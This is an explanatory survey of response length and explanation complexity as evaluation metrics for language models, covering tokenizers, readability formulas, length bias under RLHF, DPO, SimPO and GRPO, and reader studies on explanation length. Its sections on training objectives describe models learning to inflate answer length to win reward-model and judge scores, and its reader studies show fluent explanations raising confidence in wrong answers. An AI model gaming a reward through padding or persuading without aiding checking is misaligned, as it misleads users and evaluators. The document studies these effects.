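# Response length and explanation complexity as evaluation metrics for language models

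## What length and complexity metrics measure

Researchers usually compare language models by accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Many also report response length, which is the size of the answer a user sees, and explanation complexity, which is how hard an explanation is to follow.

Suppose a user asks which planet in the solar system is the largest. One model replies in 12 words: "The largest planet in the solar system is Jupiter, a gas giant." A second model gives the same answer in 120 words, adding the diameter in miles and kilometres, a comparison of masses, a remark about the Great Red Spot and a last sentence that repeats the answer. Everything in both replies is true, so both get full marks for accuracy. The accuracy score doesn't reflect that the second reply takes ten times as long to read, costs more to produce and makes more claims that could have been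 wrong. The second reply could still be the better one if the user was curious about Jupiter.

### Units of length

Researchers count length in tokens, words or characters. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, the entries in a model's vocabulary, which are usually words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Developers build this vocabulary from a large body of text, commonly by starting with small units and repeatedly merging pairs that often occur side by side. Common words therefore tend to take one token and rare words several. Since developers use different texts and rules, the same sentence can have different token counts in two models.

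Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, measured how much token counts differ between tokenizers. They ran ten tokenizers, from models current in late 2025, on 50 samples of each of eight kinds of text and divided the number of characters by the number of tokens. For emojis and numbers, the highest ratio among the tokenizers was about twice the lowest. For the other kinds, which included essays, web pages and Python code, the gap was roughly 20 to 50 per cent. Essays also had about 25 per cent more characters per token than technical papers, so an answer full of technical terms has more tokens than a plain one with the same number of characters.

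The same study gives evidence against the popular rule that one token equals about 0.75 words. Over the 10,000 most frequent English words, the DeepSeek and Mistral tokenizers averaged closer to 0.6 words per token, while the Claude and Gemini tokenizers stayed well above 0.75 for the 5,000 most common. For words drawn at random from a large English lexical database, the ratio fell to between 0.35 and 0.45.

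Tokenizers can produce different token counts for the same text, and the gap is wider for some other languages than for English. In *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026), the highest count for an identical English text was 1.22 times the lowest across the tokenizers compared. The ratio was above 5 for Tamil and Khmer, and lowest for programming languages, at 1.09 to 1.21. Even in English, a 20 per cent difference in token counts between two models may come from their tokenizers alone.

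Even a single model can produce the same text with different token counts. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) reports an experiment that ran each prompt through a model 100 times, changing only the random seed. Some outputs had identical text but different token counts because the model had built the text from different tokens. In one such pair, the second output cost 7.7 per cent more than the first under per-token pricing.

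Words are closer to what a reader experiences, and counting them works well for English prose but badly for code. A counter that splits text at spaces finds three words in the command "wc -l file.txt" and one in the expression "s.split()", but these counts are a poor guide to how long either takes to read. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so word counts in those languages depend on the software used to find word boundaries.

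Characters avoid both difficulties, so *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) uses them to compare models from many providers. The unit still needs a definition, because computers store text as bytes and a letter outside the Latin alphabet often takes several. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), Bangla used the fewest prompt tokens per byte of three languages but twice as many per character as English, because a Bangla character averages 2.64 bytes.

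Formatting also distorts character counts. Models often write asterisks and hash signs that appear to the user as bold type and headings, and Borisov and colleagues leave these marks out of their counts. Character and word counts don't measure layout, so a bulleted list may take up twice as much of the screen as a paragraph with the same count.

### Reasoning length and excess length

Many current models generate a long working text before they answer, which some services hide and others show in a separate panel. Reasoning length is the number of tokens a model generates while working towards its answer. It should be counted separately from response length because the two can differ greatly. *Two Emojis of Difference* includes a task in which eight systems reply with emojis. On each Bangla item, Grok-4-Fast averaged 294.7 output tokens and showed the user 2.6 emojis. That is more than 100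 tokens per emoji, compared with averages of 1.4 to 4.4 for the other seven systems. Nearly all of Grok-4-Fast's tokens were hidden reasoning, so ranking the systems by total output tokens would make it look wordy even though its visible answers were very short.

Researchers need only response length to study the burden on readers, but they need both counts to study how much computing a model uses or how long users wait.

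Neither count separates necessary text from padding. An answer of 400 words is short for a question about the causes of the First World War and absurd for a question about the freezing point of water. Excess length deals with this by subtracting a baseline: it is response length beyond the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. If L is the length of the response and B the length of that shortest answer, then

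excess length = max(0, L − B)

For the question about the largest planet, the shortest sufficient answer is "Jupiter", which has 7 characters. The 12-word reply above has 63, so its excess length is 56 characters. The formula has a minimum of zero so that a model can't earn credit for an answer that is too short to be sufficient. Using a difference instead of a ratio also keeps very short baselines from dominating the results. The 12-word reply, for example, is only one sentence but is nine times as long as its baseline.

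This measure requires someone to write the baseline and defend it. That is feasible for questions with one short answer, such as those in Borisov and colleagues' benchmark YapBench, but much harder for a request to explain a disease to a patient, because informed people will disagree about what is sufficient.

### Explanation complexity

The oldest measures of complexity are readability formulas, which estimate the difficulty of a text from the length of its sentences and words. Two of them, both associated with the plain-English advocate Rudolf Flesch, appear constantly in research on language models. *Flesch Score (Flesch Reading Ease and Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level)* gives them as follows:

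Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − (1.015 × ASL) − (84.6 × ASW)

Flesch-Kincaid grade = (0.39 × ASL) + (11.8 × ASW) − 15.59

ASL is the average sentence length in words, and ASW is the average number of syllables per word. Reading Ease scores run roughly from 0 to 100, with higher scores for easier texts. The grade corresponds to a year of American schooling, so a seventh-grader, who is about twelve years old, should be able to read a text at grade 7.

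A text of 100 words in 5 sentences, with 150 syllables, averages 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word. Its Flesch Reading Ease score is 206.835 − 20.3 − 126.9, or about 59.6. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59, or about 9.9. The table adds two variations on this text.

| Text | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Reading Ease | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 5 | 150 | 59.6 | 9.9 |
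| Twice as long, same averages | 200 | 10 | 300 | 59.6 | 9.9 |
| Original, each sentence cut in two | 100 | 10 | 150 | 69.8 | 6.0 |

Doubling the text does not change either readability score, because both formulas use only averages. In the last row, splitting the sentences with full stops lowers the grade by almost four years while the length stays the same. Length and readability are therefore separate measures, and reporting one does not replace reporting the other.

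Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) derived the grade formula from tests of 531 enlisted members of the US Navy, reported in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*. Each sailor took a standard reading test, then read nine of eighteen training-manual passages with every fifth word removed and filled in the gaps. The researchers assigned each passage the reading grade at which half of the readers could fill in at least 35 per cent of the gaps. They then fitted the weights on sentence length and syllables that best reproduced these grades, and described the resulting formula as specifically for Navy use.

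Kincaid and colleagues also wrote that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade, but some of the errors in their own results were larger. A passage on when to salute had a measured grade of 5.8, and the formula gave 9.3. A passage on the construction of rope had a measured grade of 16.1, and the formula gave 11.8. They also noted that a writer can easily lower a score by cutting sentences in two, as in the last row of the table.

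Later evidence on explanations of science is less favorable to the Flesch-Kincaid grade. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The Flesch-Kincaid grade had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings, Flesch Reading Ease 0.29 and the best formula 0.37, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Readers gave one summary, about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome, 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, but most of the formulas placed it at college level or above. The summary uses long medical terms but explains them, describing the syndrome as "a very serious lung disease". Formulas that count syllables penalize the long terms and take no account of the explanations. The 60 summaries cover only ten papers, which is too few to settle which formula is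 best but enough to discourage using the Flesch-Kincaid grade alone. Language models that rated the same summaries did better, with correlations of up to 0.56, though this is still only moderate agreement.

Counting jargon is a more direct way to measure complexity. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026) measures jargon as the percentage of words that are missing from the Dale-Chall list of 3,000 familiar English words. This catches short technical terms that a syllable count misses, such as "allele" and "codon". It also doesn't account for definitions, because a term still counts as jargon when the text explains it.

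Panigrahi and August also measure information, which they define as the number of independent facts in a response. They use GPT-4.1 to split the text into single claims and count them, and they check 25 of the examples by hand. Information density is this count divided by the number of words. Two answers with ten facts each are equally informative, but a 60-word answer requires closer attention than a 200-word one.

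These measures have some support from readers. Panigrahi and August gave 16 people, most with a scientific background, a slider that changed the complexity of a chatbot's answers on unfamiliar topics. When they moved the slider down, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter text. But some simpler versions were longer than the harder ones, so ranking them by length would have put their complexity in the wrong order. The model had used the extra words to elaborate on the same material.

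For mathematics, code and other chains of reasoning, researchers can count steps, but it is difficult to decide what counts as one step. "17 × 6 = 102" is one step, while "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, 60 + 42 = 102" reaches the same result in three and is easier for most people to follow. A higher step count can mean a longer argument, a more finely divided one, or both, so the count is hard to interpret without the rule used to divide the text.

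### Reasons for reporting length and complexity

The most obvious reason length matters is that longer replies take more time to read. At an assumed speed of 240 words a minute, the 12-word reply about Jupiter takes 3 seconds and the 120-word reply takes 30. The difference is minor for one question, but someone who asks an assistant fifty questions a day would spend more than twenty extra minutes reading.

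Longer answers also tend to cost more money, because providers commonly charge by the token. Borisov and colleagues note that the cost of running a model rises roughly in line with the number of tokens it generates. At an illustrative price of 10 dollars per million output tokens, 150 unneeded tokens in each answer add 1,500 dollars to the cost of a million answers. Token counts are a rougher guide to the provider's expense than to the customer's bill, because the expense also depends on how many requests a processor handles at once. In a *Token-as-a-Utility* calculation for one model on one processor, the cost of an output token falls by a factor of 22.5 when the processor goes from handling one request at a time to handling 70 together.

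Length and complexity may also affect checkability, meaning how accurately and quickly a reader can tell whether an explanation is right. Each extra sentence gives the reader more to check, and errors are easier to overlook in a longer explanation. But an explanation that skips intermediate steps may leave the reader with nothing to check except the conclusion. Only experiments with readers can show which effect is larger for a given kind of task.

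A longer answer may be longer because it contains more information, so length alone does not show that a response is faulty. For example, a patient who asks about a new medicine is better off with an answer that mentions the side effects. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) are otherwise critical of length as a goal, but they accept that rewarding it may be legitimate when longer answers are also more informative. Borisov and colleagues likewise plan to add tasks where detail helps, such as teaching and step-by-step instructions, so that their benchmark does not reward curtness.

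### Preference training and win rates

The question of content or bulk is especially important because developers use comparisons between answers to train models as well as to rank them. A developer first trains a model to predict text and then to imitate good example answers. Next, in preference training, the developer trains the model on judgements of which of two answers is better.

The data are paired comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The preferences can come from different sources. Singhal and colleagues used one set in which people compared answers, a second based on each answer's upvotes on a technical forum, and a third in which a language model wrote both a good answer and a deliberately unhelpful one to the same prompt.

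From these pairs the developer trains a reward model, a model that gives any answer a score. Written R(x, y), the score depends on the prompt x and the answer y. The Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns two scores into a probability that a judge prefers the first answer to the second:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(R(x, y₁)) / [exp(R(x, y₁)) + exp(R(x, y₂))]

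The formula depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, the probability that the first answer is preferred is one half. If the first answer scores 2 and the second 1, the probability is about 0.73, the same as for scores of 7 and 6. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to the judges' choices. The formula has no term for accuracy, clarity or length, so the reward model learns whatever features of the text help to predict those choices.

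The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The language model writes an answer to a training prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the language model accordingly, over many thousands of prompts. A reward model is only an imperfect copy of its judges' preferences, so a language model that pursues the score without restraint can end up with strange text that scores well and reads badly. Developers guard against this with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The quantity that training maximises is then

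R(x, y) − λ × D_KL

where D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model comes to favour answers that the starting model would rarely have written. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty; Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 in their standard runs. This KL penalty restrains every kind of change, length included, but it is not a length penalty, which is a deduction from or scaling of the reward that grows with output length.

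Researchers test whether training has worked by comparing the new model's answers with those of an older one. Paying people to read thousands of pairs is slow and expensive, so many studies use a language model as an automatic judge to compare or grade answers. They usually report a win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which a model's answer is preferred. Singhal and colleagues, for instance, used a panel of 12 simulated annotators on 500 test prompts for each task. A model that won 290 of 500 comparisons would have a win rate of 58 per cent, and a rate of 50 per cent would mean the two models were level.

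Suppose a model wins 58 per cent of comparisons with answers twice as long as its rival's. Its answers might have contained more useful material, or the judge might have had a length bias, a tendency to score answers by length when quality is the same. Singhal and colleagues warn that their own simulated annotators may have this bias. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the win rate alone. They need either pairs of answers that differ only in length or a statistical correction such as the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long.

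## How training objectives can favour longer answers

Training can teach a model to write longer answers even if nobody asks for them. This can happen in reinforcement learning with a reward model, and in a simpler method called Direct Preference Optimization, when longer answers are preferred more often in the preference data. It can also happen in Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm common in training for mathematics, even when the reward does not depend on length.

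### Reward models and the KL penalty

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on comparisons in which an answer 100 tokens longer than its rival wins 60 per cent of the time. (The numbers are illustrative.) The reward model learns from these choices regardless of whether the longer answers won on content or because of length bias.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds that the first answer wins. Odds of 60 to 40 equal 1.5, whose natural logarithm is 0.405. The reward model therefore fits the data best if 100 extra tokens add 0.405 to the score. If the score rises linearly with length, each extra token adds 0.00405.

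Reinforcement learning then maximises the reward minus the KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution to this problem, which they take from earlier work:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model writes answer y to prompt x, and π* is the probability after ideal training. λ is the weight of the KL penalty, and Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training thus multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score.

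This exponential can turn a mild preference into a strong one. If judges prefer an answer that is 100 tokens longer, but otherwise the same, 60 per cent of the time, the odds in its favour are 1.5 to 1. With λ = 0.1, dividing the score by λ raises those odds to the tenth power. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the longer one is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as the other after ideal training.

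The effect on average length depends on how much the starting model's answers vary. Assume that their lengths for a given prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s = 60 tokens. Assume also that the reward depends only on length, or that its other components are unrelated to length. If a is the slope, the new probability of length L is proportional to

exp(−(L − μ)² / 2s²) × exp(aL / λ)

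Completing the square in the exponent gives another normal distribution, with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + as²/λ. The average length therefore rises by

as² / λ = 0.00405 × 3,600 / 0.1 ≈ 146 tokens

A model that averaged 200 tokens before training would average 346 afterwards. This increase is length inflation if the added text brings no matching gain in quality. The KL penalty does not prevent it, because the longer answers raise the average score by 0.59 and the penalty is only 0.30.

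The result is sensitive to each of the inputs, as these variations show.

| Wins for an answer 100 tokens longer | Standard deviation of length | KL weight | Rise in average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 tokens | 0.1 | 146 tokens |
| 55% | 60 tokens | 0.1 | 72 tokens |
| 60% | 30 tokens | 0.1 | 36 tokens |
| 60% | 60 tokens | 0.04 | 365 tokens |
| 60% | 60 tokens | 1 | 15 tokens |

Halving the standard deviation of answer length cuts the rise in length to a quarter, because a starting model whose answers vary less in length gives long answers very little probability for training to increase.

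The effect of the KL weight depends on the scale of the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing the KL weight by that number. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically but differ in scale can therefore produce language models that write answers of different lengths.

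Parts of the example resemble real training. Its KL weight of 0.1 lies between the 0.04 and 0.12 that Singhal and colleagues used, and they found that larger values hindered training. All three of their preference datasets leaned slightly towards longer answers. Reward models trained on this data gave scores that correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72, more strongly than the slight lean would suggest.

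The other assumptions are less certain. The new average is 2.4 standard deviations above the old one, and fewer than 1 per cent of the starting model's answers would be that long. A reward model trained on typical answers has little data at such lengths, so its scores there may not be linear in length. Training may also stop well before reaching the ideal solution, or a token limit may cut off the longest answers. However, the rise would be larger than the formula gives if real lengths have a longer right tail than a normal distribution.

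Other qualities that judges value may also correlate with length. If length and reward are jointly normal, the rise in average length equals their covariance divided by λ. A reward for completeness can therefore lengthen answers even without a separate term for length.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. They rearranged the solution above to write the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

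R(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Papers on DPO call the KL weight β instead of λ. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. This leaves a loss that a developer can minimise directly on pairs of answers:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in rewards into a probability.

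DPO has the same ideal solution as reinforcement learning with a reward model. If β is 0.1 and longer answers win as in the example above, average length would again rise by 146 tokens in theory. The loss also shows how training can get there. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = β Σ_t log[π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

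In this formula, y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward. A longer answer adds more terms to it, so small changes per token can accumulate into a larger margin between the preferred and rejected answers.

Suppose training raises the probability of every token in the preferred answer by 5 per cent and leaves the probability of the rejected answer unchanged, with β = 0.1. The natural logarithm of 1.05 is 0.0488. If the preferred answer has 100 tokens, its implicit reward rises by 0.1 × 100 × 0.0488 = 0.49, and the predicted probability that it is preferred rises from 0.50 to 0.62. If it has 400 tokens, the reward rises by 1.95 and the probability reaches 0.88. The same change per token therefore lowers the loss much more for the longer answer.

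A language model ends its text by generating a special end marker. Raising the probability of a 400-token answer makes its tokens more likely at hundreds of positions where the model could have stopped, which tends to make the end marker less likely there. This effect can carry over to new answers, making them longer.

The sum also applies to rejected answers, so a long rejected answer can lose probability just as easily. The sum favours length mainly when preferred answers are usually longer than rejected ones. DPO also gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, because it weights each pair by the probability that the model assigns to the wrong choice. In the example, this weight falls from 0.50 to 0.38 for the 100-token answer and to 0.12 for the 400-token answer.

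### Averaging over tokens in SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the sum with an average. The reward in their method is

R_SimPO(x, y) = (β / |y|) × log π(y | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The loss is

loss = −log σ( R_SimPO(x, y_w) − R_SimPO(x, y_l) − γ )

with γ as a target for how far the preferred answer's reward should exceed the other's. A 5 per cent rise in every token's probability now adds 0.0488β to the reward, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 400.

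Dividing by length is especially important in SimPO because it does not use the starting model's probabilities. Suppose every token in two answers has a log-probability of −1. The sum is −100 for an answer of 100 tokens and −400 for one of 400. If the longer answer is preferred, a reward based on sums ranks the pair incorrectly. To correct this by changing only the longer answer, training would have to raise its average log-probability above −0.25, which means raising the probability of a typical token from 37 per cent to more than 78 per cent. Meng and colleagues warn that inflating the probabilities of long sequences in this way can make the text degenerate. DPO avoids this starting imbalance because it measures change from the starting model, so both answers begin with an implicit reward of zero.

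Meng and colleagues tested the division by retraining two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral without it. They evaluated the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Without the division, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent for one version and from 32.1 to 19.1 per cent for the other. The models also produced long, repetitive passages.

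The comparison between SimPO and DPO gave less consistent results. Meng and colleagues measured the correlation between answer length and average log-probability per token on held-out answers. It was 0.82 for SimPO without division by answer length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. This suggests that DPO favours longer answers more than SimPO does, but that measuring change from the starting model, as DPO does, removes part of this tendency.

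The lengths of newly written answers did not follow that ordering. SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four training set-ups, by up to 26 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, and shorter in the fourth. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not fully reflect how long a model's answers are.

*SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* argues that SimPO gains little from length, citing as evidence a length-controlled win rate that is higher than the raw win rate. The length-controlled rate was higher in three of the four set-ups. In the fourth, which used the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the raw rate was higher, at 34.8 per cent against 32.1.

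### Group Relative Policy Optimization

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Developers often use it to train models on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if not. The outputs usually include the working as well as the final answer, so the lengths below count both.

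For each question, the model writes a group of G outputs. The algorithm gives each output an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes the tokens in that output more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Leaving out the KL penalty, the GRPO loss is

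loss = −(1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t min[ r_i,t A_i , clip(r_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ]

Here |o_i| is the number of tokens in output i, and r_i,t is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the output. The clip function and the minimum together limit how much one round of training can raise the objective by moving this ratio away from 1.

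Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced a length bias to the factor 1/|o_i|. The table illustrates this with a group of four outputs. Two are right and two are wrong, and each pair has one output of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. The mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right outputs have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The table shows the weight on each token at the start of an update, leaving out the factor 1/G. The last column uses Liu and colleagues' correction, with 1,000 as the constant divisor.

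| Output | Advantage in GRPO | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 | +0.0005 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.0005 |

GRPO divides each output's loss by its length, so each token of a wrong 1,000-token output receives a tenth of the penalty on each token of a wrong 100-token output. Training therefore discourages long mistakes less than short ones, and the remaining mistakes tend to be longer. Among right outputs, the division favours short ones because it gives their tokens a larger positive weight. Whether average length rises or falls depends on the balance between these two effects.

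Liu and colleagues call their corrected algorithm Dr. GRPO. It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by each output's length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation of rewards. That division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always answers correctly or almost always answers incorrectly.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics. Output length and reward rose together under both algorithms. Under GRPO, outputs kept getting longer even as reward improved more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong outputs were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, and they report that Dr. GRPO maintained reasoning performance.

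These results support the derivation, but length also rose under Dr. GRPO, the corrected algorithm, so dividing by length cannot explain all of the growth. Dr. GRPO also removes a second division, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

Training runs that use the same named algorithm can differ in whether they have this bias. The formula for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that Singhal and colleagues used, does not divide by output length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined. They suspect it came from code for the first stage of training, where the division is harmless because developers pack text into blocks of equal length. Conversely, the GRPO formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses the probability of each whole output and does not divide by length.

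*RL in Name Only?* (2025) makes the same argument about long mistakes and reports an experiment with a simpler training method. Training on both right and wrong outputs produced longer text than training on right outputs alone. The bias could explain this, but the wrong outputs may also have been longer to begin with, in which case the model trained only on right outputs learned from shorter examples.

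### Measured lengths of right and wrong answers

In *R2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the lengths of right and wrong answers separately during GRPO training. They used the first 100 test questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Between training step 100 and a late stage of training, the average length of wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while that of right answers stayed near 212. The derivation predicts that wrong answers lengthen and right answers shorten. Wrong answers did lengthen, but only by 5 per cent, and right answers did not shorten.

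Wrong answers were already about a third longer than right ones at step 100. The gap was 70 tokens at that point, and the final gap was 83. The measurement does not show how much of the 70-token gap existed before training began.

Even the 14-token increase has another possible explanation. As a model improves, the questions it still gets wrong are likely to be harder. If harder questions need more working, the average length of wrong answers will rise without any bias in the algorithm. The average also comes from a small share of the 100 questions, because Wang and colleagues' GRPO models answered 81 to 89 per cent of the full test set correctly. The training set-up capped sequences at 512 or 768 tokens, depending on the model, which may have limited the growth.

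### The size of each effect

The derivations show the direction of each objective's effect on length, but not its size in practice. To predict how much a reward model would lengthen answers, a researcher would need to know how steeply its score actually changes with length, how much the starting model's answers to each prompt vary in length, and how far training moves the model towards the ideal solution.

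Measured growth in response length is also hard to attribute to a single cause. Singhal and colleagues saw average length rise from 100 to 230 tokens in one PPO experiment, and their reward models clearly gave longer responses higher scores. But they trained with TRL, one of the five libraries in which Liu and colleagues later found the division by output length. Part of the change could therefore have come from the code, which might have increased or reduced the reward's effect.

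A bias in the formula may also make little difference to a study's results. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on right outputs with training on wrong ones, then repeats the comparison with Liu and colleagues' corrected algorithm. The performance trends stayed the same, so the division by length doesn't explain them, although it could still have changed the length of the models' outputs.

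A cleaner estimate of a training objective's effect on length requires changing one term of the objective while keeping the data, starting model and token limit fixed. Meng and colleagues came close to this in their test of SimPO, where dividing the reward by length shortened answers in most comparisons, by up to 25 per cent.

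## How readers judge longer and more complex explanations

If readers favour longer or more elaborate explanations, preference training will teach models to write them. Whether that is a problem depends on what the extra text does for readers, which experiments measure through four outcomes:

- Preference: which explanation a reader chooses or rates more highly.
- Confidence: how likely the reader thinks it is that the answer is right.
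- Understanding: what the reader can recall or apply afterwards.
- Accuracy in spotting errors: how often the reader accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Together with the time this takes, it measures checkability.

An explanation can please and convince readers without helping them spot errors. For example, if a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine and supports it with a fluent paragraph, a reader may like the paragraph, feel sure of the dose and be able to repeat the argument, but still miss the error. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) makes a similar distinction between plausibility, which is whether an explanation appears coherent and understandable to people, and utility, which is whether it helps them reach a goal such as a more accurate decision.

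### Preference and perceived understanding

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) cite psychological research in which people favoured explanations that were longer, more detailed or seemingly more informative. In their own experiment, 308 adults in the United States answered factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. Some of Theta's replies contained only an answer, and others included a paragraph of explanation as well.

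Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each reply justified its answer. Including an explanation raised the average rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones, so readers thought explained wrong answers were just as well justified as explained right ones. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71 to 28 per cent for right answers and from 65 to 28 per cent for wrong ones.

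A reply that gives no reasons is bound to score poorly for justification, so these ratings show that people value having an explanation, but not that they prefer long explanations to short ones.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) found some evidence that people prefer shorter explanations of what BDI agents do. These agents are programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user instead asks why the agent took its own card and not a colleague's, the explanation has only two parts: the agent had a card, and it prefers to use its own.

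Winikoff also found some evidence that these shorter explanations led to more trust, more confidence that the system was correct and greater perceived understanding. In some situations, a full explanation did worse than none. The agents follow explicit rules, so the results may not apply to chatbots. The shorter explanations left out only what was irrelevant to the question, so the experiment supports cutting irrelevant material more than it supports brevity in general. The slider experiment by Panigrahi and August points the same way, since participants who wanted less jargon outnumbered those who wanted a shorter text.

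Perceived understanding is what readers report about themselves, and people can feel they understand an explanation that is wrong. Measuring actual understanding requires a test, such as the gap-filling exercise Kincaid and colleagues gave to sailors, or a new problem that the reader can solve only by applying the explanation.

### Explanation length and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, directly tested how the length of a model's answer affects people's confidence in it. They recruited 301 people in the United States, 179 of whom took part in the experiment on length. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Two groups saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and a third saw trivia questions answered by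 GPT-4o. The researchers chose to include questions on which the models were unsure, so the models' accuracy was only 50 to 63 per cent.

The explanations came in three lengths. For the long versions, the researchers gave the model no instruction about length, and the median was 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. For the short versions, they asked for as few words as possible, and the medians were 24 to 34 words. The shortest versions had a median of 9 words and gave no reasons, only the answer and a statement of certainty such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Each length came in three levels of certainty: "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure".

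Longer explanations made people more confident. Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference, and treat anything above 10 as strong evidence. The Bayes factor was 25 for long explanations against short ones, and above 100 for short explanations against those without reasons. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not the size of the effect.

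The extra confidence did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. To measure this, Steyvers and colleagues calculated the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. Readers scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the 9-word versions. The Bayes factor was 0.23, which is moderate evidence of no difference.

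The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers were more informative than their explanations. When the researchers calculated the same measure from these probabilities, it was between 0.75 and 0.78. It was only 0.59 to 0.60 for readers of the models' ordinary explanations, which were written without instructions about length or certainty.

The experiment does not show whether extra words alone raise confidence, because the long explanations also contained more reasons. Shortening could even introduce mistakes. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the right answer was that they then have the same velocity. A short explanation justified this by claiming that collisions conserve velocity, but they conserve momentum, not velocity. A reader who knew some physics might have lost confidence in the right answer because of this error.

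Most participants did not have that kind of knowledge. Participants in the multiple-choice groups also chose an answer after seeing the model's, and 82 per cent of their choices matched it. When they chose differently, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time.

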